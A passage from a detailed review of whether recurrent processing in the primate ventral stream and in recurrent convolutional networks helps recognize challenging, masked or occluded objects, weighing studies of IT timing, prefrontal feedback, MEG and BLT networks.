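If the first wave of activity is feedforward and later activity is not, a feedforward network should resemble early IT responses more than late ones. To test this, Kar and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of AlexNet's fc7 activity to each site's responses to half of the images, then predicted that site's responses to the other half. They fitted new weights for each time window. The score is the percentage of explainable variance that the predictions account for, where explainable variance is the variation across images that remains after correcting for recording noise.

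AlexNet explained 44.3% of this variance between 90 and 110 ms, but less than 20% after about 150 ms. The calculation for each window included only images that IT had not yet solved, so later windows contained a larger share of challenge images. This shift explains only part of the drop, because the fit also worsened over time within each group, and it worsened significantly more for challenge images than for control images.

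Four deeper feedforward networks (two Inception networks and two ResNets, all with more than 20 layers) explained 5.8 percentage points more of the late IT responses than AlexNet and two similar eight-layer networks did. CORnet, a shallow network with lateral connections, also explained more than the eight-layer networks. Its first two passes were the better match for early IT responses, and its later passes for late ones.

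Kar and colleagues conclude that extra layers and recurrence are to some extent equivalent, as we would expect from unrolling. Their network comparison therefore cannot show that late IT activity is recurrent, and the case for recurrence also depends on anatomy. The ventral stream has few areas, so it probably cannot add processing steps the way an engineer adds layers, but it can reuse its existing connections. Even the deeper networks left most of the variance in late responses unexplained.

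### Do newer networks do better?

In *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019) used the solution times to test networks. They applied the same decoding procedure to the activity of CORnet-S, a successor of CORnet, and compared its solution times with those of the monkeys. The correlation was 0.25. They did not train the network on solution times, but they selected its final version by an average of four scores that included this one. The IT layer of CORnet-S had only two time steps, assigned to the periods before and after 150 ms, so the network could do little more than sort images into early and late.

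Feedforward networks scored zero on this test only because their activity does not change over time. In *Recurrent Connections in the Primate Ventral Visual Stream Mediate a Trade-Off*, Nayebi, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2022) found a way to score them too. The deep feedforward networks matched the monkeys' solution times less well than the best recurrent networks of moderate size did. Only some of the recurrent circuits they tried predicted late responses well, and the circuits that predicted neural responses best also matched the solution times best.

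The most recent comparison is less favourable to recurrence. In *Better, But Not Sufficient*, Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026) recorded from 131 IT sites in two monkeys watching 300 ms videos. Feedforward networks predicted responses fairly well between about 90 and 180 ms, but much less well between 480 and 570 ms. Recurrent networks did about as well as feedforward ones. Networks trained on video were modestly better in the late period.

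In this experiment, "late" instead refers to responses several hundred milliseconds after a moving scene starts. *Dynamic Object Processing in Macaque IT Cortex*, a conference abstract on similar recordings, reports that IT responses stayed reliable throughout the videos, with a correlation of about 0.62 between halves of the data, so the late responses are not just noise.

Dunnhofer and colleagues also replaced the objects with random pixels that moved in the same way. A decoder trained on IT responses to the normal videos could still identify the direction of motion, but decoders trained on the networks' activity could not. Networks in 2026, including the recurrent ones in this comparison, therefore still lacked something that IT does with moving images. The experiment did not test whether the same networks would predict the late responses to Kar's still images.

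### Masking challenge and control images

Kar and colleagues also tested whether monkeys need the late activity to recognize challenge images. They showed each image for a shorter or longer time and followed it immediately with a scrambled picture for 500 ms. The table gives the monkeys' d′ for control images minus their d′ for challenge images:

| Image duration before the mask | Difference in d′ |
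|---|---|
| 34 ms | 0.50 |
| 67 ms | 0.81 |
| 100 ms | 0.33 |
| 167 ms | 0.40 |
| 267 ms | −0.02 |

(The paper gives the fourth duration as 167 ms in the text and 134 ms in the figure.) The difference was significant at every duration except the longest, when the mask came too late to have an effect.

The ceiling effect that complicated Tang and colleagues' masking result is less of a problem here, because monkeys recognized the two groups of images about equally well without a mask. But any mask that cuts short the response in IT should impair recognition more for images that IT solves later, whatever the cause of the delay. The experiment is therefore good evidence that monkeys use late IT activity, but weaker evidence that recurrence produces it.

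### How strongly a delay supports recurrence

If neighbouring stages of the ventral stream are 10 to 15 ms apart, 30 ms is enough for at least two more stages of processing. Kar and colleagues suggest that IT could exchange signals with V4, V2 and V1, or receive them from the prefrontal cortex or subcortical structures, or that the lateral connections within IT might be enough. The recordings could not distinguish these possibilities, so the researchers called for experiments that switch off one circuit at a time. Kar and DiCarlo later switched off part of the prefrontal cortex.

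Changes inside single neurons could also alter the response over time, for example if their synapses weaken with use. *Task-Driven Convolutional Recurrent Models of the Visual System* (2018) tested this idea with a network whose units had their own decay times but no recurrent connections between them. This network fitted late responses in V4 and posterior IT less well than a recurrent network did. Single-neuron effects are therefore unlikely to explain all of the late activity, although a more detailed neuron model might have fitted better.

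A third possibility is that some information arrives later. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026), in *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, recorded from V4 and IT at the same time while two monkeys viewed 1,000 photographs from 100 categories. They looked for times when V4 activity improved the prediction of IT activity over a prediction from IT's own earlier activity alone, and found two. V4 activity at 46 ms helped predict IT activity at 74 ms, and V4 activity at about 80 ms helped predict IT activity at about 120 ms. The early prediction resembled the early layers of a feedforward network trained on object categories, and the late one resembled its late layers.

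The second signal from V4 could come from recurrence in V4 or in the areas below it, or it could have travelled up through slower feedforward fibres. Anthes and colleagues think recurrence is likely but acknowledge that their analysis is correlational. Either way, the usual picture of a single feedforward wave followed by recurrence seems too simple, and so does treating everything before about 150 ms as feedforward.

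Their results also affect what an object solution time means. A decoder using IT activity from the best single 10 ms window identified the category of 23.5% of the images. A small recurrent network given 20 windows in sequence identified 42.5%. The same network identified at most 25.4% when given only the average activity, so its advantage came from the order and content of the sequence, not from its greater complexity.

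An object solution time assumes a decoder that uses only one time window. If the areas that receive signals from IT combine information over time, they may reach the answer earlier or later. In a related result, Kar and colleagues had found that decoders trained on activity at 110 to 120 ms lost more than half of their accuracy when applied to activity after 140 ms. The difference in solution time between challenge and control images could well persist with another decoder, since the same decoder was used for both groups. But its size might change, and Anthes and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of image.

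The delay, the equal onset times and the effect of masking together make recurrence the most plausible explanation, although none of them is a direct observation of a recurrent signal.

### Late activity as an error signal

Even if late IT activity is recurrent, it could signal a mismatch in the first estimate of what the object is, rather than a better estimate. Issa, Cadieu and DiCarlo (2018), in *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream*, found signs of this in regions of IT that respond to faces.

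Researchers rearranged the parts of a monkey's face within its outline and found 21 arrangements that excited posterior IT, the first of three stages within IT, almost as strongly as the normal face did. Eight were consistent with a face seen from the front, and the other 13, including one with a single eye in the middle, were not.

Between 60 and 90 ms, 66% of the 115 sites in posterior IT responded more strongly to the normal arrangements. Between 100 and 130 ms only 34% did, and most sites now preferred the wrong arrangements. In anterior IT, the last of the three stages, neurons developed a preference for normal arrangements and kept it.

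This reversal is hard to explain if feedback simply strengthens the features of a recognized object, as in Wyatte and colleagues' bicycle example, because posterior IT's preference for normal faces should then have grown stronger. Issa and colleagues could not reproduce the reversal with feedforward models, even after they added adaptation, lateral inhibition or normalization, which scales a neuron's response by the activity around it. A model that computes prediction errors did reproduce it. In this model, a higher area predicts the activity of a lower area, and some neurons signal the difference. The signal fades for a normal face, which matches the prediction, but persists for a face with an eye in the wrong place.

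The stronger late response to challenge images would fit this account if the first wave of activity in IT often represents the wrong object and so conflicts with the image. The poor match with AlexNet, which has no error signals, would also fit. The brain might use these signals to correct its current answer, or only to adjust its synapses so that it does better next time. In the second case, recurrence would still occur but would not help the brain recognize the current image.

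That second version is hard to reconcile with the solution times, because the object's identity in a challenge image becomes readable from IT at around 145 ms. IT may well contain both error signals and improving estimates. The two experiments are also hard to compare directly, since Issa and colleagues used only faces and their late window ended before the typical challenge image was solved.

### From challenge images to adversarial ones

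Whether an image counts as a "challenge image" depends on how AlexNet, a network from 2012, performs on it. Deeper networks failed on fewer of the 1,320 images, and the images they did fail on had even longer solution times in IT, so the link between a network's errors and late solutions is not specific to AlexNet. But the list of images that supposedly need recurrence gets shorter whenever someone builds a better feedforward network, even though the monkeys still process those images the same way.

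The properties usually used to describe difficult images were poor predictors of which images IT solved late. An occluder, a small object or an object far from the centre of the image made a late solution slightly more likely, and the paper does not name clutter among the significant predictors. The difference in d′ between monkeys and AlexNet was a better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.44. Some of that correlation may come from how the measures are defined, because a higher monkey d′ both widens the gap with AlexNet and raises the level that the decoder has to reach.

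This is compatible with the results with fragments, because Tang and colleagues varied how much of an object was visible and held most other things constant, whereas many properties varied at once in Kar's images. It suggests that occlusion is only one of several reasons an image might need more processing.

This experiment is closer to adversarial attacks than the experiments with fragments were, because the researchers chose its images by a network's errors. But selecting images still differs greatly from optimizing them. The 266 challenge images are a fifth of a set that the researchers assembled without trying to make AlexNet fail, and none of them contained an adversarial perturbation.

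An image with a small perturbation computed against AlexNet would meet the definition of a challenge image if monkeys still recognized it. The perturbation might cause an error in the first wave of activity in IT, which recurrence corrects some 30 ms later. Or it might exploit a weakness peculiar to AlexNet and leave the first wave intact, in which case IT would solve the image as quickly as a control image and recurrence would not explain the monkeys' success. Object solution times could distinguish the two explanations, but Kar and colleagues did not run that test.

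## Which pathway carries the late signal: occlusion, masking and inactivation studies

Late activity in IT could come from lateral connections within IT, feedback between neighbouring areas of the ventral stream, or signals from outside the stream. Models often rely on one of these routes without evidence for it over the others. Tang and colleagues made all the recurrent connections in their network lateral, although field potential recordings and masking experiments cannot establish that the brain completes objects that way. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* supports recurrent models in its introduction by noting that the ventral stream has about as many feedback connections as feedforward ones, but this is not evidence about lateral connections.

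The word "local" adds to the confusion. Wyatte and colleagues use "local recurrent processing" for feedback between neighbouring areas, while *Beyond core object recognition* uses almost the same phrase for connections within each layer of a network. Evidence for one is therefore easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

### Switching off part of the prefrontal cortex

The ventrolateral prefrontal cortex (vlPFC) exchanges signals with V4 and IT. Kar and DiCarlo (2021), in *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Needed by the Primate*, tested whether late IT activity depends on vlPFC. They inactivated parts of vlPFC with a drug and recorded from IT while monkeys discriminated between objects.

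The inactivation made IT activity after 150 ms less accurate at identifying the object in view. The monkeys also got worse at recognizing images whose objects normally become identifiable late in IT activity, and the size of this deficit matched the loss in IT. Both their choices and their IT activity became more like those of feedforward networks.

This is stronger evidence than a delay or a masking effect because the researchers changed one part of the circuit and the late activity changed with it. If the drug had only made the monkeys less attentive, it is not obvious why the damage would be concentrated in the late response. But vlPFC also sends signals to V4, so its contribution could reach IT indirectly, and IT may still need its lateral connections to use what arrives.

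The timing suggests that vlPFC does not fully explain the delay. In the 2019 recordings, the median solution time in IT for challenge images was 145 ms, slightly before the period, starting at 150 ms, in which inactivation caused a deficit. The delay also appeared in monkeys that only had to look at the images. Perhaps another route produces the first part of the delay and vlPFC contributes later, mainly for the slowest images. This comparison is rough because 150 ms is a convenient boundary and the two figures come from different experiments.

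vlPFC might send IT new information, or it might mostly read out what IT already represents. The conference abstract *Evidence that Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Not a Readout of the Ventral* (Wehrheim and Kar, 2026) reports recordings from 437 neurons in IT and 234 in vlPFC while two macaques viewed 1,320 images. Decoders trained on vlPFC activity did not match the monkeys' behavior better than decoders trained on IT, which is evidence against vlPFC being a later stage that reads out IT. Activity in vlPFC accounted for about 10% of IT responses, and for much more with late-solved images. Removing the part of IT activity that could be predicted from vlPFC made decoding worse, most of all for late-solved images.

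Wehrheim and Kar conclude that vlPFC provides information that feedforward IT activity lacks. Their last analysis supports this only weakly, because vlPFC also receives signals from IT, so removing everything the two areas share removes information IT sent as well as information it received. The inactivation experiment is therefore still the main reason to think that the signal travels from vlPFC to IT.

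Other areas outside the ventral stream can influence IT. Van Dromme, Premereur and colleagues (2016), in *Posterior Parietal Cortex Drives Inferotemporal Activations During Three-Dimensional Object Vision*, temporarily inactivated a small area in the parietal lobe of macaques. Functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow, then showed weaker responses in IT, and the monkeys became worse at judging three-dimensional structure. Blood flow changes over seconds, so this method cannot separate an early input to IT from a late one.

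### Two response peaks in V4

Fyall, El-Shamayleh and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic representation of partially occluded objects in primate prefrontal and visual cortex*, looked for signs of prefrontal feedback one stage lower, in V4. Two macaques saw a reference shape for 600 ms and, after a 200 ms gap, a test shape for 600 ms. They reported with an eye movement whether the shapes matched. Randomly placed dots covered part of the test shape, and larger dots hid more of it.

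In vlPFC, 216 neurons responded to the test shape, and the amount of occlusion affected 98 of them. Of these, 71 tended to respond more strongly when more of the shape was hidden. They also distinguished the two shapes better when dots covered the shapes. In V4 and IT, by contrast, occlusion usually weakens responses and makes them less selective. Because the vlPFC neurons distinguished the shapes, task difficulty alone can't explain their responses.

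Of 85 V4 neurons, 30 had two separate peaks in their response:

| | Median time after the test shape appeared |
|---|---|
| Early peak in V4 | 84 ms |
| Peak in vlPFC (occlusion-sensitive neurons) | 157 ms |
| Late peak in V4 | 214 ms |

The early peak was strongest for uncovered shapes and shrank as occlusion increased. Between the early and late peaks, responses to moderately occluded shapes recovered relative to those to uncovered shapes. V4 neurons with two peaks also distinguished occluded shapes better around the late peak than around the early one, but showed no such improvement for uncovered shapes.

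We would expect this order of events if V4 sends a weak signal to vlPFC, which strengthens it and sends it back. But the researchers recorded from the two areas in separate sessions, so they could not check whether a strong vlPFC response preceded a strong late peak on the same trial. They also did not inactivate vlPFC. They think feedback from IT is an unlikely source because their IT neurons, like those in V4, were more selective for uncovered shapes, but they do not rule it out.

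Lateral connections may also be involved. The 57 ms gap between the median peak in vlPFC and the late peak in V4 is longer than a relay across one or two synapses should take. Fyall and colleagues suggest that a few fibres from vlPFC reach V4 and that lateral connections then spread the signal. In that case both feedback and lateral connections would contribute to the late peak, and blocking either would weaken it.

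In a control experiment, vlPFC neurons responded less when the dots had the same colour as the background, which made parts of the shape look missing rather than covered. The prefrontal signal therefore seems to depend partly on seeing an occluder. It may contribute less to recognizing fragments on a plain gray screen, like those in Tang and colleagues' main experiment.

### Two models of the late peak

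To test whether feedback could produce these responses, Fyall and colleagues built a model with two V4 units, each preferring one of the shapes, and two vlPFC units. If we leave out noise and some of the firing thresholds, one V4 unit and its vlPFC partner follow these equations, with time in milliseconds:

50 · dr/dt = −r + F(u + feedback from vlPFC)

20 · dp/dt = −p + g · F(input from V4)

Here r is the firing rate of the V4 unit, p is the firing rate of the vlPFC unit, and u is the input to V4 from lower areas. F is a function that rises with its input and then levels off. The gain g multiplies the response of the vlPFC unit and grows with the amount of occlusion. In the main simulation, signals between the areas take 40 ms in each direction.

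An uncovered shape drives V4 strongly, but the gain on V4's signal to vlPFC is low, so vlPFC responds weakly and sends little back. With moderate occlusion, V4 responds less, but the higher gain more than compensates, and feedback from vlPFC produces a late peak in V4. With very heavy occlusion, V4 sends too little for the gain to amplify.

Removing parts of the model shows what each one does:

- Without feedback, V4 has no late peak.
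- Without the gain, vlPFC responds most to uncovered shapes, and V4 does not become more selective for occluded ones.
- Without a threshold on the feedback, V4 units also have a large late peak for the shape they do not prefer.
- Without adaptation, which shuts off the input from V4 once vlPFC becomes active, the two areas keep exciting each other.

The researchers chose the parameters to reproduce their recordings, and the model receives the level of occlusion as an input instead of computing it from the image. The model also has no IT and no lateral connections within V4. So feedback from vlPFC is necessary for the late peak in this model, but it may not be necessary in the brain.

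Choi, Pasupathy and Shea-Brown, who also worked on the 2017 paper, obtained a delayed V4 peak from a different idea in *Predictive coding in area V4 and prefrontal cortex explains dynamic discrimination* (2016). In their model, the prefrontal cortex predicts V4 activity, and the late peak appears when these predictions travel back to V4. Because both amplification and prediction can produce a late peak, we cannot infer from the peak alone which of these computations the brain performs.

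If the early response favoured the wrong shape, the amplifying model would strengthen the error, because each vlPFC unit sends its strongest feedback to the V4 unit that drives it most. A predictive circuit could at least signal the mismatch, as in the model that Issa and colleagues tested.

### Timing in the human brain

*Beyond core object recognition* used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. MEG tracks brain activity millisecond by millisecond but locates it only roughly. Fifteen people saw objects for 34 ms that were fully visible, 60% hidden or 80% hidden. The researchers tested whether a classifier could use the MEG signal to distinguish between the images in a pair.

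The classifier first succeeded at 79 ms and did best at 139 ms for uncovered objects. With 60% of the object hidden, these times rose to 123 ms and 199 ms. With 80% hidden, it never did reliably better than chance, although people still did.

A mask did not significantly affect the classifier's accuracy for uncovered objects, but it lowered accuracy between 185 and 237 ms for objects that were 60% hidden. With the mask, the classifier could not reliably distinguish these hidden objects at any time. If masks removed only recurrent processing, we might expect some information from the first feedforward wave to survive. Either that wave carries very little information about a heavily covered object, or MEG is too noisy to detect it, or the mask also disturbs feedforward processing.

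The researchers argue that the late signal came mostly from lateral connections. Their main evidence comes from training a classifier at one moment and testing it at others. Before the peak, the classifier worked for unoccluded objects only close to the moment of training, as expected if each stage passes its information on to the next. For occluded objects, it worked over a wider range of times around the peak, so the activity was more sustained. The most informative sensors also stayed over the left temporal lobe from 110 to 200 ms, whereas earlier studies had found that prefrontal feedback acts mainly after 200 ms.

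This evidence distinguishes sustained activity from a passing wave better than it distinguishes lateral connections from feedback. IT and neighbouring areas could exchange signals without changing which sensors are informative. The decoding peak, at 199 ms, is also too close to 200 ms to rule out prefrontal involvement. The researchers accept that long-range feedback may play a part, especially when objects appear on natural backgrounds. In 2019, Kar and colleagues mostly showed objects on unrelated backgrounds, which may explain part of the disagreement about the prefrontal cortex.

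The same paper compares people with AlexNet and with a recurrent network that has lateral connections in each layer. Both networks have the same number of feedforward convolutional layers and were trained on ImageNet. The researchers trained linear classifiers on each network's activity at two of the three occlusion levels to sort cars, motorcycles, deer and camels, then tested them at the remaining level. The recurrent network matched human accuracy at every level, while AlexNet matched it only for uncovered objects.

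When objects were 60% hidden, both networks matched the MEG data about equally well between 80 and 150 ms, but the recurrent network matched better between 151 and 300 ms. The recurrent network no longer matched the data for occluded objects when it was read out before its lateral connections had acted.

These results are evidence for extra processing in general, but not for lateral connections over feedback, because the comparison did not include a network with feedback. The researchers think the key difference from AlexNet is the number of successive nonlinear steps.

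Mohsenzadeh, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, made recognition difficult by showing pictures briefly instead of hiding parts of them. Seventeen people watched sequences of 11 pictures, each shown for 17 or 34 ms, and reported whether they had seen a face. The sixth picture was the target, either a face or another object, and the pictures before and after masked it. Even at 17 ms per picture, people detected faces well above chance (d′ = 1.95).

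To find where the signals came from, the researchers combined MEG with functional MRI. They worked out which pictures produced similar MEG signals at each moment, then checked whether the same pictures produced similar MRI responses in early visual cortex or in IT. The table gives the peak times in milliseconds after the target appeared. In the slowest condition, the targets appeared one at a time, without masks.

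| Time per picture | Telling single pictures apart | Telling faces from objects | Early visual cortex | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ms | 121 | 136 | 104 | 131 |
| 34 ms | 100 | 169 | 87 and 169 | 166 |
| 17 ms | 96 | 197 | 80 and 202 | 195 |

Faster sequences cut the first response short but delayed category information. Merely slowing a feedforward wave should have delayed both peaks. With fast sequences, early visual cortex also became active again at about the time IT distinguished faces from objects, which Mohsenzadeh and colleagues interpret as feedback from IT. The renewed activity also suggests that masks do not block recurrence completely, so people may still use it to recognize a masked picture.

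The feedback interpretation has three weaknesses. The renewed activity in early visual cortex was not statistically significant at 17 ms per picture. It also peaked only 3 to 7 ms after IT, leaving very little time for a signal to travel back through several areas, although feedback could have begun before IT reached its peak. The timing is also compatible with a third area driving both IT and early visual cortex. The experiment separates early from late activity well but does not identify the source of the late activity.

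### Feedback between neighbouring areas

Wyatte and colleagues use timing to separate feedback within the ventral stream from signals from frontal and parietal areas. They report that attention signals from those areas reach early visual cortex at 150 to 170 ms at the earliest, and usually at 200 to 300 ms. Transcranial magnetic stimulation, which disturbs a patch of cortex with a magnetic pulse, has an effect before then. They describe an experiment by Koivisto and colleagues in which pulses over V1 and V2 between 90 and 210 ms after an image made people worse at judging whether it contained an animal. Camprodon and colleagues found that pulses over V1 impaired performance in two separate periods, at about 100 ms and about 220 ms.

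On this account, the pulse at 100 ms interrupts feedback from nearby areas and the pulse at 220 ms interrupts attention. But Wyatte and colleagues acknowledge that an early pulse might also interrupt delayed feedforward signals. They consider this unlikely for clear images, partly because IT first responds before 100 ms. That timing is doubtful for people, whose first responses seem to come later than those of monkeys.

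The same review summarizes their own masking experiment, which used objects that were partly hidden or low in contrast. A mask that followed the object by 100 ms had little effect when the object was clear, but a much larger one when it was heavily occluded or faint. A faint object has no missing parts to fill in, so if the mask disrupted recurrence, recurrence would have to do more than complete objects, perhaps by strengthening weak responses. But as with Tang and colleagues' fragments, the mask may simply have disrupted weak signals the most.

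Temporarily silencing a brain area by cooling it gives more direct evidence. Hupé and colleagues, whose work the review also covers, cooled V5, a motion area that sends feedback to V1, V2 and V3. Neurons in those three areas then responded much less to moving bars, especially when the bars had low contrast. This shows that feedback from a higher visual area can strengthen weak responses in lower ones. However, V5 lies outside the ventral stream, and the monkeys were not recognizing objects.

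In a model, researchers can remove one kind of connection and keep the other. The network of O'Reilly and colleagues has feedback between layers and lateral inhibition within each layer, which limits activity to roughly the most active 15 to 25% of units. To test how feedback contributes to recognizing occluded objects, they set the feedback weights to zero and kept the inhibition. Wyatte and colleagues report from simulations with this kind of network that responses to occluded objects strengthened over time only with feedback, and that masks interfered with this strengthening. O'Reilly and colleagues describe lateral inhibition as critical for coping with occlusion too, so the two kinds of connection have different roles in their model.

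The model did not need feedback or lateral connections to recognize uncovered objects. It recognized 92.2% of new examples when it combined several views of each, and a feedforward network trained to have similarly sparse activity reached 94.6%. A comparable test in monkeys would have to silence the feedback fibres from IT to V4 while sparing the lateral connections within IT, or the reverse.

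## Convolutional networks with lateral connections on cluttered and occluded digits

Removing the feedback from a model like O'Reilly and colleagues' shows what that model relies on, but a network trained without feedback might have learned to compensate. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), compares networks that had lateral connections, feedback, both or neither from the start of training. All of them learned to recognize digits partly covered by other shapes.

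Engineers had already added lateral connections to convolutional networks for a different reason. Liang and Hu (2015), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Network for Object Recognition*, valued them because unrolling such a network can make it arbitrarily deep without adding weights. With fewer weights, their network outperformed the best models of the time on four standard sets of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and SVHN), none of which was designed to test occlusion.

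### The BLT update and its controls

Spoerer and colleagues' networks have two hidden convolutional layers. Let h(t, m) be the activity of layer m at step t, with the image as layer 0. The input to a layer is then

z(t, m) = W_B ∗ h(t, m−1) + W_L ∗ h(t−1, m) + W_T ∗ h(t−1, m+1) + b

Here ∗ is convolution, and b is a learned constant for each feature. W_B, W_L and W_T are the bottom-up (feedforward), lateral and top-down (feedback) weights. The bottom-up term uses activity from the current step, so the image passes through both layers within one step. The lateral and top-down terms use activity from the previous step and are zero at the start, so every recurrent network begins with an ordinary feedforward pass.

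Each layer then sets negative values to zero and applies a fixed normalization, in which strong responses slightly weaken the responses of other features at the same position. All the networks, including the feedforward ones, use this normalization.

Leaving out terms of the equation gives four architectures. Since recurrent connections add weights, the researchers also trained two larger feedforward networks as controls:

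| Network | Connections | Trainable weights |
|---|---|---|
| B | bottom-up only | 9,898 |
| BT | bottom-up and top-down | 19,114 |
| BL | bottom-up and lateral | 28,330 |
| BLT | all three | 37,546 |
| B-F | bottom-up only, with 64 features per layer instead of 32 | 38,218 |
| B-K | bottom-up only, with 5 by 5 kernels instead of 3 by 3 | 26,794 |

Both layers have lateral connections, but top-down connections run only from the second layer to the first. Each set of recurrent connections has 3 × 3 × 32 × 32 = 9,216 weights, so BL adds twice as many weights as BT. Comparing BL with BT therefore does not isolate the effect of the connections' direction.

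The recurrent networks run for four steps on an unchanging image. Training penalizes errors at every step, and the researchers scored the answer at the last one. The readout takes the highest activity of each of the 32 features anywhere in the image and converts these values into ten outputs, one per digit. This discards position, so the hidden layers have to group the strokes that belong together.

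Spoerer and colleagues consider B-K the better control because it gives each unit more connections without adding units. But neither control repeats its computation, so the recurrent networks still perform more successive steps than the feedforward ones.

### Debris, overlapping digits and noise

The digits all had the same font, colour and size and varied only in position. Convolution handles changes of position well, so the difficulty came almost entirely from what covered the digits. In the "debris" task, 10, 30 or 50 fragments cut from other digits lay on top of one target. The fragments have digit-like features too, so a network that merely counted such features would make errors. In the "clutter" task, three, four or five whole digits overlapped, and the network had to identify them all. Each condition had 100,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels.

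A further task added random noise to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The table gives the percentage of errors to one decimal place:

| | B | B-F | B-K | BT | BL | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debris, 10 fragments | 6.2 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Debris, 30 fragments | 40.7 | 31.2 | 11.7 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Debris, 50 fragments | 75.6 | 68.5 | 29.6 | 17.0 | 11.1 | 9.3 |
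| Clutter, three digits | 9.4 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Clutter, four digits | 16.0 | 12.4 | 9.4 | 10.9 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| Clutter, five digits | 19.6 | 16.5 | 14.0 | 15.8 | 12.3 | 11.5 |
| MNIST, no noise | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MNIST, moderate noise | 13.0 | 10.6 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, strong noise | 39.0 | 35.2 | 17.4 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 8.9 |

Comparing the recurrent networks with B at 50 fragments overstates the benefit of recurrence, because B had barely learned the digits. The same trained network misclassified 79% of digits even without debris. B-K misclassified only 0.34% of digits without debris, fewer than any recurrent network, but almost 30% of those under heavy debris. B-K is the more informative comparison, since it had learned the digits and failed because of the debris.

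Lateral connections helped most with debris. BL made 68% fewer errors than B-K with 30 fragments and 62% fewer with 50. Adding top-down connections to BL made a significant difference only when the debris was heavy, reducing the error rate from 11.1% to 9.3%.

Recurrence helped much less when digits overlapped. With five digits, BL made only 12% fewer errors than B-K, and BT made more errors than B-K. As the number of digits rose, the recurrent networks' errors generally grew about as fast as those of the feedforward networks. This is likely because a network can ignore debris altogether, but a digit that covers another is also a target, so suppressing it would cause an error.

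Under strong noise, BT made half as many errors as B-K, and BL did significantly worse than BT. These results contradicted the researchers' prediction that recurrence should not help with noise. They had reasoned that the best linear filter for a fixed feature, such as an edge, stays the best when independent noise is added.

### How a lateral kernel could help

A lateral kernel can spread evidence across a covered area. Suppose five units in a column respond to a vertical stroke, and an occluder hides the middle of the stroke. The bottom-up input is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. If each unit also receives half the previous activity of the units directly above and below, the middle unit gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 at the second step, which equals the bottom-up input it would have received if the stroke had been visible there.

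The kernel can also suppress the response to an occluder. Suppose the occluder's edge gives a horizontal-stroke unit at the middle position a bottom-up input of 0.8. If the vertical-stroke units above and below each inhibit it with a weight of −0.5, the unit's total input is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the layer sets its activity to zero.

These numbers are invented. The kernel has the same weights at every position, so it would also fill a real gap between two strokes and erase the real crossbar of a 4. To avoid such errors, the network has to learn features that distinguish an occluder's edge from part of the target.

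Lateral connections may also help by making each unit depend on a larger part of the image over time. A second-layer unit depends on a patch of 8 by 8 pixels in B and 14 by 14 in B-K. In BL, the patch grows to 20 by 20 by the fourth step, more than half the width of the image. Spoerer and colleagues suggest that patch size explains why B-K was the best feedforward network and why BT, which lacks lateral connections, was often the weakest recurrent one. They did not establish whether the recurrent connections filled in the hidden parts of digits, suppressed the occluders or helped assign edges to objects.

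### Discounting the occluder

In *Recurrent Connections Aid Occluded Object Recognition by Discounting Occluders*, Ernst, Triesch and Burwick (2019) looked for signs of suppression inside a BLT network. They placed two to four digits in front of a target in a simulated three-dimensional scene. The recurrent networks again made fewer errors than the feedforward ones. This time B-K did no better than B, so the benefit of larger kernels seems to depend on the kind of occluder.

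For each image, the researchers measured how far the last hidden layer's activity was from its activity for the target alone and for each occluder alone. They divided the first distance by the second, so a ratio below one means the activity is closer to that for the target. The ratio fell over the four steps. Lateral and top-down weights became slightly negative on average during training, as expected if they mostly suppress activity.

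The falling ratio is weaker evidence than it may seem. Training rewards the network only for classifying the target, not the occluders, so almost any network that improves over its four steps should show this fall. Ernst and colleagues also offer another explanation for the negative weights, which may keep activity near the point where the units switch on.

Ernst, Burwick and Triesch's later paper, *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis* (2021), adds a more convincing observation. They showed a BLT network unoccluded digits, which it had not seen in training. At the first step, the network's activity for occluded digits of different classes was mixed. By the last step, its activity for the occluded digits of each class was close to its activity for unoccluded digits of the same class. The average recurrent weight was clearly negative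 in both layers (about −0.12 and −0.13), while the average bottom-up weight was positive in some training runs and negative in others.

The same paper shows that a network's earlier activity can also bias its answer to an ambiguous image. Ernst and colleagues trained recurrent networks on uncovered digits and then showed them sequences in which one digit gradually turned into another, such as a 9 into a 4. The networks changed their answer at different points depending on the direction of the sequence, an effect called hysteresis.

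Networks can discount an occluder without recurrence. Kang and colleagues found that their recurrent networks recognized a hidden item better after identifying the item in front. They also built feedforward networks that identified the two items at different layers. Networks that identified the front item at the earlier layer recognized the hidden item better than those with the reverse order, even though both performed the same number of computations before identifying the hidden item.

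### What the recurrent signal contains

To suppress clutter, a network needs information about which part of the image to keep. Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann (2021), in *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks*, tested whether recurrent connections carry that kind of information. They placed a digit or an item of clothing in one quarter of an image, together with pieces of seven other objects that they had cut into nine blocks and shuffled. The target varied in size and orientation. The network classified it into one of 20 categories with 81.2% accuracy.

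It had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, with lateral connections in each layer and top-down connections that reached all the way back to the image. Unlike the networks of Spoerer and colleagues, it multiplied bottom-up and recurrent signals:

activity = (bottom-up response) × (1 + recurrent signal)

A recurrent signal of 0 leaves the bottom-up response unchanged, and a signal of −1 removes it. Because the recurrent signal acts by multiplication, a bottom-up response of zero stays zero. Recurrence in this network can therefore strengthen or remove a response, but it cannot directly fill in a hidden part.

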